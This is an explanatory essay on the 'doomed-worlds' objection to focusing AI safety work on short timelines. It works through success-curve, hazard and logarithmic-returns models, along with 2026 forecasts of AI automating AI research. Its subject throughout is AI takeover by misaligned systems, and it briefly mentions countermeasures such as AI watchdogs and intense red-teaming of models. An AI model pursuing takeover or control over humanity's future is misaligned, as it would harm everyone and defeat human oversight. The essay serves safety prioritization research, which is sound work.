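# The doomed-worlds objection to prioritizing short AI timelines

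## What is the doomed-worlds objection?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. This debate mostly concerns *AI takeover*, in which misaligned systems (those whose goals differ from what people intended) gain lasting control over humanity's future. Nobody knows when AI might become capable of that. *AI timelines* are beliefs about when AI will become advanced enough to transform the world, and someone who expects this soon has "short timelines". Anyone who chooses a project or career in AI safety is therefore also choosing, knowingly or not, which arrival dates to prepare for.

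The doomed-worlds objection to prioritizing short AI timelines holds that, in the scenarios where AI arrives soonest, the world may be so badly prepared that a little more work would hardly change the outcome. If so, the same work would do more good in scenarios where AI is still some years away.

Its target is an older argument that looks hard to fault. If transformative AI comes very soon, only the people already paying attention will get to do anything about it, and they will not have long. If it comes in twenty years, many more people will have joined them, and one extra contribution today will vanish into a much larger total. So each contribution counts for more in the short scenario. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the case in roughly this form, adding that people have a better idea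 of what will be useful in a near scenario than in a distant one. The near scenario did not have to be likely. Eight estimates from the institute's researchers had a median that made AI "soon" only 0.22 times as probable as AI "later", and the first of two rough models still valued direct work on the soon scenario about three times as highly. (The second model counted only the way work today draws in more work tomorrow, and it favoured the later scenario by about half.)

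### The accounting

The disagreement is easier to follow with the value of a piece of work split into factors:

**value of work = probability of the timeline × change in the chance of success × value of succeeding**

Success here means avoiding AI takeover. The middle factor is the *marginal effect*, or how much a small amount of extra work changes the chance of a good outcome.

Cotton-Barratt's version has only the first two factors, v = p × m, so it in effect treats averting a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever the catastrophe would come. The third comes from Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Taylor, which multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future if takeover does not happen. A world can escape AI takeover and still end up controlled by a handful of people or locked into hastily chosen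 values, and the odds of that may depend on when the AI arrives. MacAskill and Taylor define a timeline's *leverage* as the expected good that work does if that timeline turns out to be the real one. For work against takeover, leverage is the second factor times the third, without the timeline's probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short timeline has a 20% probability and a longer one 60%, and that success is worth the same in both. A year of one researcher's time raises the chance of success by four in a million in the short world and by one in a million in the longer one. Multiplying each gain by the timeline's probability gives the short world a score of 0.8 and the longer one 0.6, so the short world wins despite being a third as likely. Now suppose the short world is in much worse shape, and the same year of work adds only half a chance in a million there. Its score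 falls to 0.1, and the longer world wins. The only factor that changed is how much the work raises the chance of success, which is also the only factor the objection disputes. An objector can therefore believe that AI will probably arrive next year, and that surviving it would be as good as surviving a later arrival, and still decline to aim at next year.

With these probabilities, the two worlds tie when a year of work has a marginal effect of three in a million in the short-timeline world. The objector therefore has to show only that the effect is smaller than that, which is enough to favor the longer timeline. A *doomed world* in the strict sense, where the marginal effect is close to zero because failure is nearly certain either way, would meet this condition, but a world can also meet it without being hopeless.

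### Unlikely, grim, or unresponsive

The doomed-worlds objection is that if AI arrives soon, extra work will make little difference. People often confuse this with two other claims, that AI will not arrive that soon and that things will probably go badly if it does. Someone who calls short timelines a lost cause may mean any of the three.

The claim about arrival dates belongs to the first factor. It is a reason to focus on later arrival dates, but it doesn't depend on short-timeline worlds being doomed, and the case for prioritizing short timelines already takes it into account.

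A world is doomed in the sense that matters here only if work can't improve its chances, and a world that will probably go badly may not meet that test. Suppose two worlds with short timelines each have a 5% chance of avoiding takeover, so that a pessimist would describe them the same way. In the first, a modest research programme would raise the chance to 8%, a larger gain than in a safer world where the same programme might raise it from 60% to 61%. In the second, which is doomed, the 5% reflects only the possibility that alignment (getting AI systems to have the intended goals) turns out to be easy, and no work that anyone could do in time would change it.

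Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks most people in the field should focus on short timelines, gave the extra danger of those timelines as one of his reasons in March 2026. In his view, most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier worlds because there is more risk to remove. The objector treats the same danger as a reason to focus elsewhere. Both sides already believe a short timeline would be dangerous, so evidence of that danger cannot settle the matter by itself. They disagree about how much effort can reduce the danger.

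### Early statements

One early version of the objection appeared in an online exchange about career advice, in response to someone's account of choosing between becoming an engineer and becoming a researcher in AI safety. A reader suggested that, on a pessimistic view, the standard path to alignment might be "so doomed" in a world fifteen years from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) that a person's impact would come mostly from longer timelines, even if those were less probable. The reader wondered whether longer timelines therefore deserve priority, but described this as a passing thought.

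The career post's author replied that whether the suggestion holds would depend on how much marginal improvement was possible in the doomed scenario, and that a world with fifteen or twenty years to go did not look completely hopeless. But the author conceded that, given real uncertainty about which role was better if timelines were short, research looked like the safer choice because it seemed better if they were longer.

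David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then about a year into a faculty job at Cambridge, was blunter in a September 2022 update to *AI x-risk reduction*, his explanation of why he chose academia over industry. He thought it a mistake to focus on whichever timelines seem most likely without also considering how tractable and neglected the work aimed at each one is. "It seems plausible that we are just screwed on short timelines," he wrote, while somewhat longer ones are more tractable. He added that so many people make this mistake that short timelines may be less neglected than they look.

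Krueger makes the unsupported inference described above, from how the short world ends ("screwed") to what work can change ("more tractable"). The second does not follow from the first without some account of how effort turns into success, and neither Krueger nor the reader of the career post supplied one. A commenter told Krueger that neglectedness should weigh heavily in the other direction. Both Krueger and the reader presented the idea as a possibility worth considering, and their statements are weak evidence that short worlds are beyond help.

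Krueger's remark about neglect has held up better. The philosopher Toby Ord made a related observation in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against short timelines, but thinks the professionals already working on the AI transition hedge strongly and may even be betting on short timelines. He is not sure, since nobody has a full picture of who is working on what.

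### How soon is "short"?

The meaning of a "short" timeline has changed a lot since 2015. That year, Cotton-Barratt used "soon" to mean within two decades, or by about 2035, and "later" to mean the five or so decades after that. Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, short timelines meant something like ten to twenty years, while today many people known for *long* timelines expect human-level AI within ten or twenty years. In a January 2026 note, MacAskill and Taylor define a short timeline as one in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027. Their medium timeline has this happening in 2035, and their long one in 2045.

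The longest timeline that Cotton-Barratt called soon is now in the middle of the range. An objector in 2026 who recommends preparing for 2035 is recommending a nine-year world, which is shorter than the fifteen-year world that the reader of the career post feared was past saving. This shift may be justified, since the field has grown and people have a much better idea of what kind of AI they are dealing with. It is also grounds for some suspicion, because objectors seem to apply the label "doomed" to whichever dates are nearest.

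Estimates of how likely the short scenario is vary with the forecaster and with what exactly is being forecast. In March 2026, Ord, Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, all had public estimates, each for a different threshold. Kokotajlo is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI development running out of control. Ord notes that Kokotajlo's median was once 2027 and then drifted later, but his group's updates during 2026 moved it earlier again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates, but in November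 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger shift.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord gave it in March 2026 | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
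| Greenblatt, March 2026 | AI fully automates AI research and development | About 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

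The main cause of the jump was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had spent months inside Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trying to work out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' models had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%.

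*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup in research labour. AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find once the easy ones are taken, so Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. If that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

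Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also updated strongly towards early full automation of AI research, the threshold that MacAskill and Taylor use, and more moderately towards runaway progress afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected further reactions, including one from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months.

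There are reasons for some caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also compared popular extrapolations with in-house data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task their AI can complete at an 80% success rate. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This serious mismatch does not directly contradict METR, because an AI that cannot finish a long project alone may still make the people around it much faster. Past forecasting errors do not support the doubters either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than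 occurred, while mostly only the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

None of this news refutes the objection, which never depended on short timelines being improbable, but it does make the objection harder to defend. In the example above, the short world had a probability of 20% and the longer one 60%, so work in the short world had to be three times as effective to be worth choosing. If the probabilities are instead 60% and 30%, which is not far from what some of these forecasters now believe, it has to be only half as effective. An objector who accepts the new forecasts must therefore argue that extra work in the short world achieves less than half of what it would achieve later, a much stronger claim than Krueger needed in 2022. On the other hand, the end of 2027 was almost two years away when MacAskill and Taylor chose it as their cutoff, and by December 2026 it was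 about thirteen months away, so work that needs two years to produce results can no longer help in that world.

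## Does a low chance of success mean that extra effort achieves little?

Krueger went from "we are just screwed" to "less tractable" without explaining how effort leads to success. People who try to explain this mostly use the *logistic success curve*, an S-shaped relation between how well prepared a world is and its chance of avoiding catastrophe. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The objection's doomed worlds would lie on the flat part at the bottom.

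### A curve with two flat ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is an early statement of the idea. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and is probably the field's best-known pessimist. In the dialogue, an investor asks a security expert to help a drone start-up whose boss has no feel for security. The investor says that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot. The expert replies that a ten-point gain isn't achievable. The odds against the project are a million to one, and some politely worded tips might improve them to 200,000 to one. That is five times better, but the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. The expert adds that if the chance were already 15%, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

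If P is the chance of success, the odds of success are P/(1 − P), so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The *log odds*, x, are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Solving for P gives the curve:

**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))**

If the chance of success, P, is plotted against the natural log of the odds, x, the slope of the curve is P(1 − P), which is greatest at 50%. Work that doubles the odds always adds about 0.69 to x, but how much it adds to the chance of success depends heavily on the starting chance.

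| Chance of success before | After doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points | Slope at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 0.01 |

(The 10% and 90% worlds have the same slope but different gains because doubling the odds is a big step. It carries the first world towards the steep part of the curve and the second away from it. For one person's small contribution, the slope is the better guide.)

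The top row illustrates the doomed-worlds objection. Work that would gain 17 points in an evenly balanced world gains one point in a world with a 1% chance. But the same curve also counts against long timelines, as the bottom row shows. If twenty years give governments and a much larger research field enough time to deal with takeover, an extra contribution has almost no risk left to remove. MacAskill and Taylor say in Forethought's note that because the risk is lower on longer timelines, there is less of it that anyone could remove. So an objector who relies on this curve cannot simply recommend the latest possible date, because the best target, other things equal, is the date at which the outcome is most in doubt.

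### Why both sides can cite the danger

Greenblatt's claim that riskier worlds offer more leverage holds on the upper half of the curve, and the objection holds on the lower half. The slope, P(1 − P), is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. In a fairly safe world, the chance of success is close to 1, so the slope is roughly equal to the risk, and a world with twice the risk has about twice the leverage. In a nearly hopeless world, the chance of failure is close to 1, so the slope is roughly equal to the chance of success, and a world with half the chance of success has about half the leverage. This is why Greenblatt's claim is sensitive, as he acknowledges, to his views on how large the risk is.

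If one world's chance of success is below 50% and the other's is above, extra effort raises the chance more in the world closer to 50%. That is the riskier world if the two chances add up to more than 100%. Extra effort therefore achieves more in a short-timeline world with a 30% chance of success than in a longer-timeline world with a 90% chance, even though the short-timeline world will probably end in takeover. If the longer-timeline world's chance were 60% instead, extra effort would achieve more there.

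Greenblatt's published numbers fit this reading. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by how much political will exists to deal with misalignment, and puts the risk of takeover at 7% with the most will and 75% with almost none. The scenarios differ in will, not arrival date, but they show that he gives even a very bad world a 25% chance of success. The slope there is about 0.19, which is three quarters of the maximum and nearly three times the slope in his safest scenario. On these numbers, leverage mostly rises with danger. Even so, he advises concentrating on two of the scenarios in between, not on the most dangerous one.

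Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), gives both arguments. If your P(doom), your estimate of the chance of catastrophe, is quite low, then much of the danger probably comes from unusually short timelines, so work should focus on them. If it is very high, the worlds that survive probably have long timelines, and work may achieve more there. Delaney cites the logistic curve for the second argument. The argument for short timelines omits the distinction between a dangerous world and one that work can improve. Thornley (2026) draws that distinction in a debate over whether AI safety is a "Pascal's mugging", a demand to act on a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit. Thornley thinks that one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is not negligible.

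With the more recent probabilities used earlier, 60% for the short timeline and 30% for the longer one, the objection succeeds only if the short world's chance of success is below about 15%. This assumes that success is worth the same in both worlds, that a year of work moves the log odds equally, and that the longer world has a 50% chance of success, which is the most favourable case for the objection. At Greenblatt's 25% for the short world, work on the short timeline is clearly worth more. The objection is much easier to defend with the older probabilities of 20% and 60%, because the short timeline can then take priority only if the longer world's chance of success is at least 91% or very low.

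### Is humanity at the bottom?

In April 2022, Yudkowsky thought that extra effort achieves little when the chance of success is low. He placed humanity in the "basement" of the curve relating effort to survival, where doubling the chance of survival takes it "from 0% to 0%". He proposed that people measure their gains in log odds instead, as a way of dying with more dignity. On that scale, doubling a minuscule chance counts as a gain of one bit. He also applied the reasoning of the doomed-worlds objection to his own career, writing that he had fought hardest when survival looked closer to 50% because effort matters more where the curve slopes.

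Log odds may help someone who has already decided to work in a bad world stay motivated, but they are no use for choosing between worlds. Doubling the odds from 0.01% scores as much as doubling them from 50%, so the scale removes the difference that the objection is about. Maximizing log odds can also mean choosing the worse option. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of an even gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival. The gamble averages 0.55%, which is better than a certain 0.5%, but its average log odds correspond to only about 0.3%, so anyone maximizing log odds would turn it down.

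One reply in the same discussion was that absolute probability is what matters in the long run, but that raising the log odds is worthwhile in the short run if you expect further gains to build on it. This is partly right, because seven doublings of the odds take a world from a 1% chance of success to 56%, and every doubling is necessary. A world that looks hopeless today is not doomed if many other people are going to improve its odds, and the value of one person's work depends on the chance of success after everyone has contributed. But a forecast of success normally includes the work that others will do, and Yudkowsky's did. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits each, then more bad news, and then extinction.

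Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, rejected this view in 2023. He put the chance of avoiding takeover above 10% even if the field stopped growing and produced no surprising insights. He thought success in such a world would take some luck and several fallible measures, including AI "watchdogs" trained to argue that other AIs are dangerous, intense efforts by companies to break their own systems before release, and training on a model's internal states. He compared these measures to a bednet full of holes, which may still keep someone from getting malaria. He found the common arguments for hopelessness plausible but thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. He concluded that any improvement in the situation raises the odds of success.

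Much of Karnofsky's case is that nobody has demonstrated doom. He said openly that he thought the burden of proof lay with the pessimists, and that many people would find his picture vague and wishful. It does count against doom in the strict sense, because at 10% a doubling of the odds is worth 8 points. It counts for less against the weaker version of the objection. On the same curve, a world at 10% responds less than any world between 10% and 90%, so Karnofsky can be right that humanity is not at the bottom while the objector is right that later worlds repay work better. (In fairness, his 10% is a floor for a world that barely tries, and he was not writing about the shortest timelines in particular.)

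### When success needs several things at once

A world can also be unresponsive because success has several requirements and another one is likely to fail. Suppose that avoiding takeover requires both a technical solution to alignment and an agreement between governments to slow down for long enough to use it. If the two are independent, the chance of success is the product of their probabilities. Suppose research raises the chance of the technical solution from 40% to 45%. If the agreement has only a 5% chance, the research raises the overall chance of success by a quarter of a percentage point (5% of 5 points). With a 60% chance of agreement, the same research would add 3 points.

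This supports the objection because some requirements depend more on time than on effort. Delaney gives international agreements as a possible example of work that must be done in sequence. In a short-timeline world, research can go well and still be wasted because the slower steps aren't completed in time.

MacAskill and Taylor use this structure to estimate the value of a future without takeover. In Forethought's note, a near-best future also requires avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as war, putting people with good enough values in a position to influence the outcome, and avoiding failures in how society reflects and bargains. For AI research automated by 2027, MacAskill gives these steps chances of 80%, 98.5%, 16% and 34.5%, each assuming that the earlier ones went well, and their product is 4.4%. Reducing the risk of takeover by five percentage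 points would therefore add about 0.2 points to the chance of a near-best future. Taylor's product is 21%, so the same reduction would add about one point. Taylor describes several of the underlying numbers as "illegible guesses", and the gap between the two estimates suggests that neither deserves much weight. A low product counts against prioritizing short timelines only if it is lower for short timelines than for longer ones. Both authors give a higher figure for 2035, but the increase is much smaller than the gap between their estimates.

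*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions behind a Google plan, which can fail if any one of them doesn't hold. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the plan would have a 43% chance of success. At 70% each, it would have a 6% chance. The essay recommends looking for alternatives. One of Google's conditions already has some, since the AI meant to help align its successors might be possible to align, its misalignment might be easy to spot, or it might not need to be aligned at all. Three independent routes with a 30% chance each would give a 66% chance that at least one works.

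There is also reason to distrust multiplying the probabilities, because the steps are unlikely to be independent. A government worried enough to fund alignment research is more likely to agree to slow down, which raises the chance of getting both. Other people are also working on the other steps. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a 2022 essay by Jeffrey Ladish, accepts that any viable plan probably needs several things to go right, but defends working on one of them even when the rest look unlikely to come together in time. If two steps have a 5% chance each and separate teams double both, the chance of overall success rises from 0.25% to 1%. That fourfold improvement is still a gain of less than one percentage point, so it adds little to the case for prioritizing the bad world over a better one.

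It also matters a great deal whether success or catastrophe requires the long list of steps. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, observes that most models of AI catastrophe have several steps, all of which must happen for things to go badly. If so, preventing any one step is enough to prevent catastrophe. Five steps at 80% each give a 33% chance of catastrophe, and halving the chance of any one of them halves the total. Pessimists can get a small chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of everything that must go right, and optimists can get a small chance of catastrophe by doing the same with everything that must go wrong, so the length of the list is not much evidence for either view.

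### How much of the curve is assumption?

If x means log odds, the formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is true by definition. But nobody has shown that the same piece of work moves the log odds by about the same amount in a bad world as in a good one, which is the substantive claim. Because a probability must stay between 0% and 100%, there is good reason to expect some flattening at both ends, but this doesn't establish where the flat parts begin or that the curve is steepest at 50%. The transition to advanced AI will happen only once, so there are no repeated trials to fit a curve to. The only support in the 2017 dialogue is a remark that success probabilities "often" follow a logistic curve.

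A different and equally reasonable assumption gives quite different answers for bad worlds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how to pace AI development, treats catastrophe as a *hazard*, a chance per month that accumulates. If the total hazard is H, the chance of getting through is e^(−H), and safety research reduces the hazard by some proportion. Research that halves the hazard throughout turns a chance of success P into its square root. A 99% chance rises to 99.5%, the same as if the odds had doubled. But a 10% chance rises to 32%, where doubling the odds would give 18%, and a 1% chance rises to 10% rather than 2%. A small proportional cut in the hazard adds most to the chance of success when that chance is about 37%. Extra research still achieves very little when the chance of success is low enough, but that chance has to be much lower than it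 would if research multiplied the odds.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same kind of hazard and assumes that a 12-month pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The same proportional cut in hazard would lower a 90% risk to 57%, a gain of 33 points, compared with 35 in the 75% case. With a logistic curve fitted to the same pause, the gain in the 90% world would be 23 points. In a world with a 99% risk, the pause would raise the chance of success from 1% to about 18% under the hazard model and about 4% under the logistic one. The 75% and 40% are judgments, so these results aren't evidence that a pause would work so well. But an objector who uses the logistic curve to dismiss the 99% world is relying on a choice of model that changes the chance of success after a pause by a factor of about four.

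Even with the right curve, a forecast may not show where a world lies on it. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* distinguishes two reasons for a middling estimate. The outcome may really be open, or it may be nearly settled without anyone knowing which way. A world with a 50% chance of success has a slope of 0.25. If the forecaster instead thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the average is still 50%, but the expected slope is only about 0.01, because extra work does almost nothing in either case. In general, the expected slope is m(1 − m) minus the variance, where m is the average chance of success and the variance measures how far apart the possibilities are. In the earlier example of a doomed world with a 5% chance, the two terms cancel and the expected slope is zero. The slope calculated from a person's P(doom) is therefore an upper limit on the expected logistic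 slope, and may be far too high.

The horizontal axis also doesn't measure hours or money, so doubling the odds might take a month's work in one world and a decade's in another. In Gan's scenario, halving the hazard once takes 2.9 months if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety. But that figure comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

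Cotton-Barratt and Ord faced this question in 2014, after advising safety researchers to focus on fast takeoffs, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or less, because little other work would get done in those scenarios. A reader asked whether the advice depended on where each scenario lay on an S-shaped curve. The reply was that it did, modestly, but that such a curve was plausible only if its horizontal axis was logarithmic. In that case, an extra unit of work probably achieves more towards the left of the curve than in the middle, so an hour of work could achieve more in a neglected world with poor odds of success than in a well-staffed world with even odds.

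## Does the objection survive uncertainty about how hard the problem is?

A success curve shows how much being better prepared would help, but someone choosing a project needs to know how much a year of work adds. That depends on how much work the problem takes, which nobody knows for alignment even to within a factor of ten. The most serious theoretical reply to the doomed-worlds objection starts from this uncertainty. If you don't know how hard a problem is, you can't easily be sure that a badly prepared world is too far from solving it for your work to matter.

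### Logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt set out the mathematics in 2014, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The essay is about problems that people need to solve only once, such as proving a conjecture or designing an economical fusion reactor. Each problem has a *difficulty*, D. Spending D units of resources solves it, and spending any less achieves nothing.

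Someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude of D will have beliefs that form a wide, smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. (Cotton-Barratt's rough criterion is that no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30% probability.) Close to any given point, such a hump is fairly flat, so he replaces it with a flat-topped box that runs from a minimum difficulty x to a maximum y. Inside the box, D is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. The chance that z units are enough is the share of the box to the left of z:

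**P(z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)**

Differentiating this gives the chance that one more unit makes the difference:

**marginal effect = 1 / (z · ln(y/x))**

Suppose a problem takes between 1,000 and a million person-years to solve (the figures are invented). A world that puts in 10,000 has a one-in-three chance of solving it, and an extra person-year adds about 14 in a million to that chance. A world that puts in 100,000 has a two-in-three chance, but an extra person-year adds only 1.4 in a million. Each doubling of the total adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whatever the starting total, a pattern called *logarithmic returns*.

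In a comparison of timelines, z is the total work everyone will have done by the deadline, which is smaller when the timeline is short. If the short world gets a tenth as much work as the long one, a unit of work achieves ten times as much there, even though the short world is more likely to fail.

The 1/z does not depend much on the box. If people have already spent z units and can see the problem is unsolved, they can rule out every difficulty below z, and the next unit adds 1/(z · ln(y/z)), which is somewhat more. Cotton-Barratt considers a Pareto distribution for someone who doesn't know even the scale of the problem. This gives α/z, where α describes how quickly the chance of very high difficulties falls off.

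### Below the minimum

The formula holds only between x and y. If a world's total work will fall short of x, an extra unit adds exactly nothing, because even the easiest version of the problem is out of reach. This is the doomed world in exact form. In the example above, a world that manages 500 person-years has no chance of success, and a hundred more would not give it one. A push of 600 would, though only just, since 1,100 person-years have a 1.4% chance of being enough. (An extra unit also adds nothing beyond y, where the problem is certain to have been easy enough.)

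Real problems can have a minimum like this. Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* that problems differ less in tractability than people tend to assume, and one reader replied with the example of the COVID vaccine. When the virus emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, so logarithmic returns would make the first few million dollars extraordinarily valuable. But going from $100 billion to $200 billion gave an appreciable chance of success, while going from $1 million to $2 million did not, because $2 million could not pay for getting doses to billions of people. The reader called logarithmic returns essentially an "ignorance prior", which anyone who understands a problem's structure can depart from.

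The 2014 essay makes the same exception. If a task consists of a puzzle of unknown difficulty plus a predictable chore that takes 1,000 units, nobody should believe that the total is below 1,000. Safety work may well include such a chore. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley (2026) expects a long stretch near the end in which researchers basically know what to do but are still working to reduce the chance of failure. Dearnaley estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, including 10,000 to 20,000 by boiler inspectors. If alignment has an equally laborious part, there might not be time to finish it in short worlds. But Dearnaley thinks AI may be able to help reliably with such detailed work within a few years, which would make the minimum much easier to reach.

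Objectors can also create a minimum accidentally, by treating their best guess of the difficulty as if it were known. If they guess that alignment takes 100,000 person-years and that the short world will manage 20,000, that world looks doomed. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) is mainly about the opposite mistake, which is to think that the world will narrowly fail to solve a problem and that one focused push will make up the shortfall. If the difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, any particular push is unlikely to be decisive, and the wider the range, the less likely it is. Cotton-Barratt commented that a single guess can equally make work look too futile. Someone who expects failure whatever they do should take into account that the problem may be easier than they think.

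This is a good reply to an objector who has only a best guess about how hard the problem is. It does not help against one who has reason to think the problem requires at least a certain amount of work, because finm's model assumes that other people's work will already bring the total between the lower and upper bounds on the problem's difficulty.

### Two models from 2015

Both of Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models comparing AI "soon" with AI "later" assume logarithmic returns. The first multiplies three ratios, each of the soon scenario to the later one except the last, which is the other way up:

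**relative probability × relative usefulness of present work × how many times more work the later problem will get**

The median estimates give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3 in favour of the soon scenario, mostly because of the factor of 10.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in the total done so far keeps the total 1% higher until the deadline. Under logarithmic returns, raising the total by 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success, whatever the total is. The benefit of a unit of work today therefore depends on the percentage it adds to the total so far, and the extra work that the later world will get no longer matters. The median estimate was that people had already done three times as much work on the later problem, so a unit adds three times as large a percentage to the total for the soon one. The result is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.7, which slightly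 favours the later scenario. Cotton-Barratt thought this model's growth assumptions were unrealistically favourable to the later scenario, and expected the truth to lie between the two results.

The models' inputs are weakly supported. The estimates of relative probability ranged from 0.17 to 1.7. Each of the other ratios had only five estimates, given without discussion, and those for relative resources ranged from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the lowest estimates together in the first model gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. The report's appendix also warns that both models' results depend considerably on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change them.

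Some independent support exists for logarithmic returns, but it mostly concerns whole fields. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, imagines a field where about as many problems take 10 to 100 units of work as take 100 to 1,000, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average. Solving the harder group takes about ten times as much work for about the same benefit, so each tenfold increase in work produces the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, reports that data on drug approvals, experience curves and past research fit this pattern. But the theory assumes many separate problems, each worth solving by itself, and Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can break down at the beginning or end of a field. Avoiding AI takeover by a deadline is closer to a single all-or-nothing problem, and a short timeline might end the work while the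 field is still near its beginning.

People can also easily overestimate how much more work the later world will get. Cotton-Barratt notes that the first model should use the average of 1/z, not 1 divided by the average of z, which can be very different. An online discussion of how much to optimize for short timelines included an extreme example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the alignment field eventually becomes 10,000 times larger and a 50% chance that it stays about the same size. On average it grows 5,000-fold, yet a contribution aimed at the later world loses only about half its value, because it keeps nearly all of its value if the field doesn't grow. The person who gave this example also thought that the timing of work might matter. If only work in the last ten years before AGI counts for much, a world with sixty years left may be no better prepared than a world with a short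 timeline.

### The reply to Krueger

Krueger's suggestion in 2022 that longer timelines are more tractable drew a reply based on the same reasoning. The commenter wrote that if the safety community kept growing at its current pace, a twenty-year world might get almost 1,000 times as much total effort as a five-year world. Their overall guess was more cautious. They estimated that each decade of delay reduces the value of direct work 20-fold because so many more people are contributing, and doubles it because the problem becomes more tractable, for a net penalty of about 10-fold per decade. A 20-fold increase per decade comes to about 90-fold over the fifteen years between the two worlds, not 1,000. Another reader would have guessed a penalty of three to five times per decade, but didn't think ten was crazy.

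The weak point is the 2-fold gain in tractability, which is a guess. Kwa's argument gives some reason to expect the gain to be small. Kwa defines tractability as the fraction of a problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the resources, and takes 10% as a baseline. Under logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for a 10% chance of a solution. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. Problems ten times more tractable than the baseline, which a single doubling would solve, are rare. So most problems should fall within a 100-fold range.

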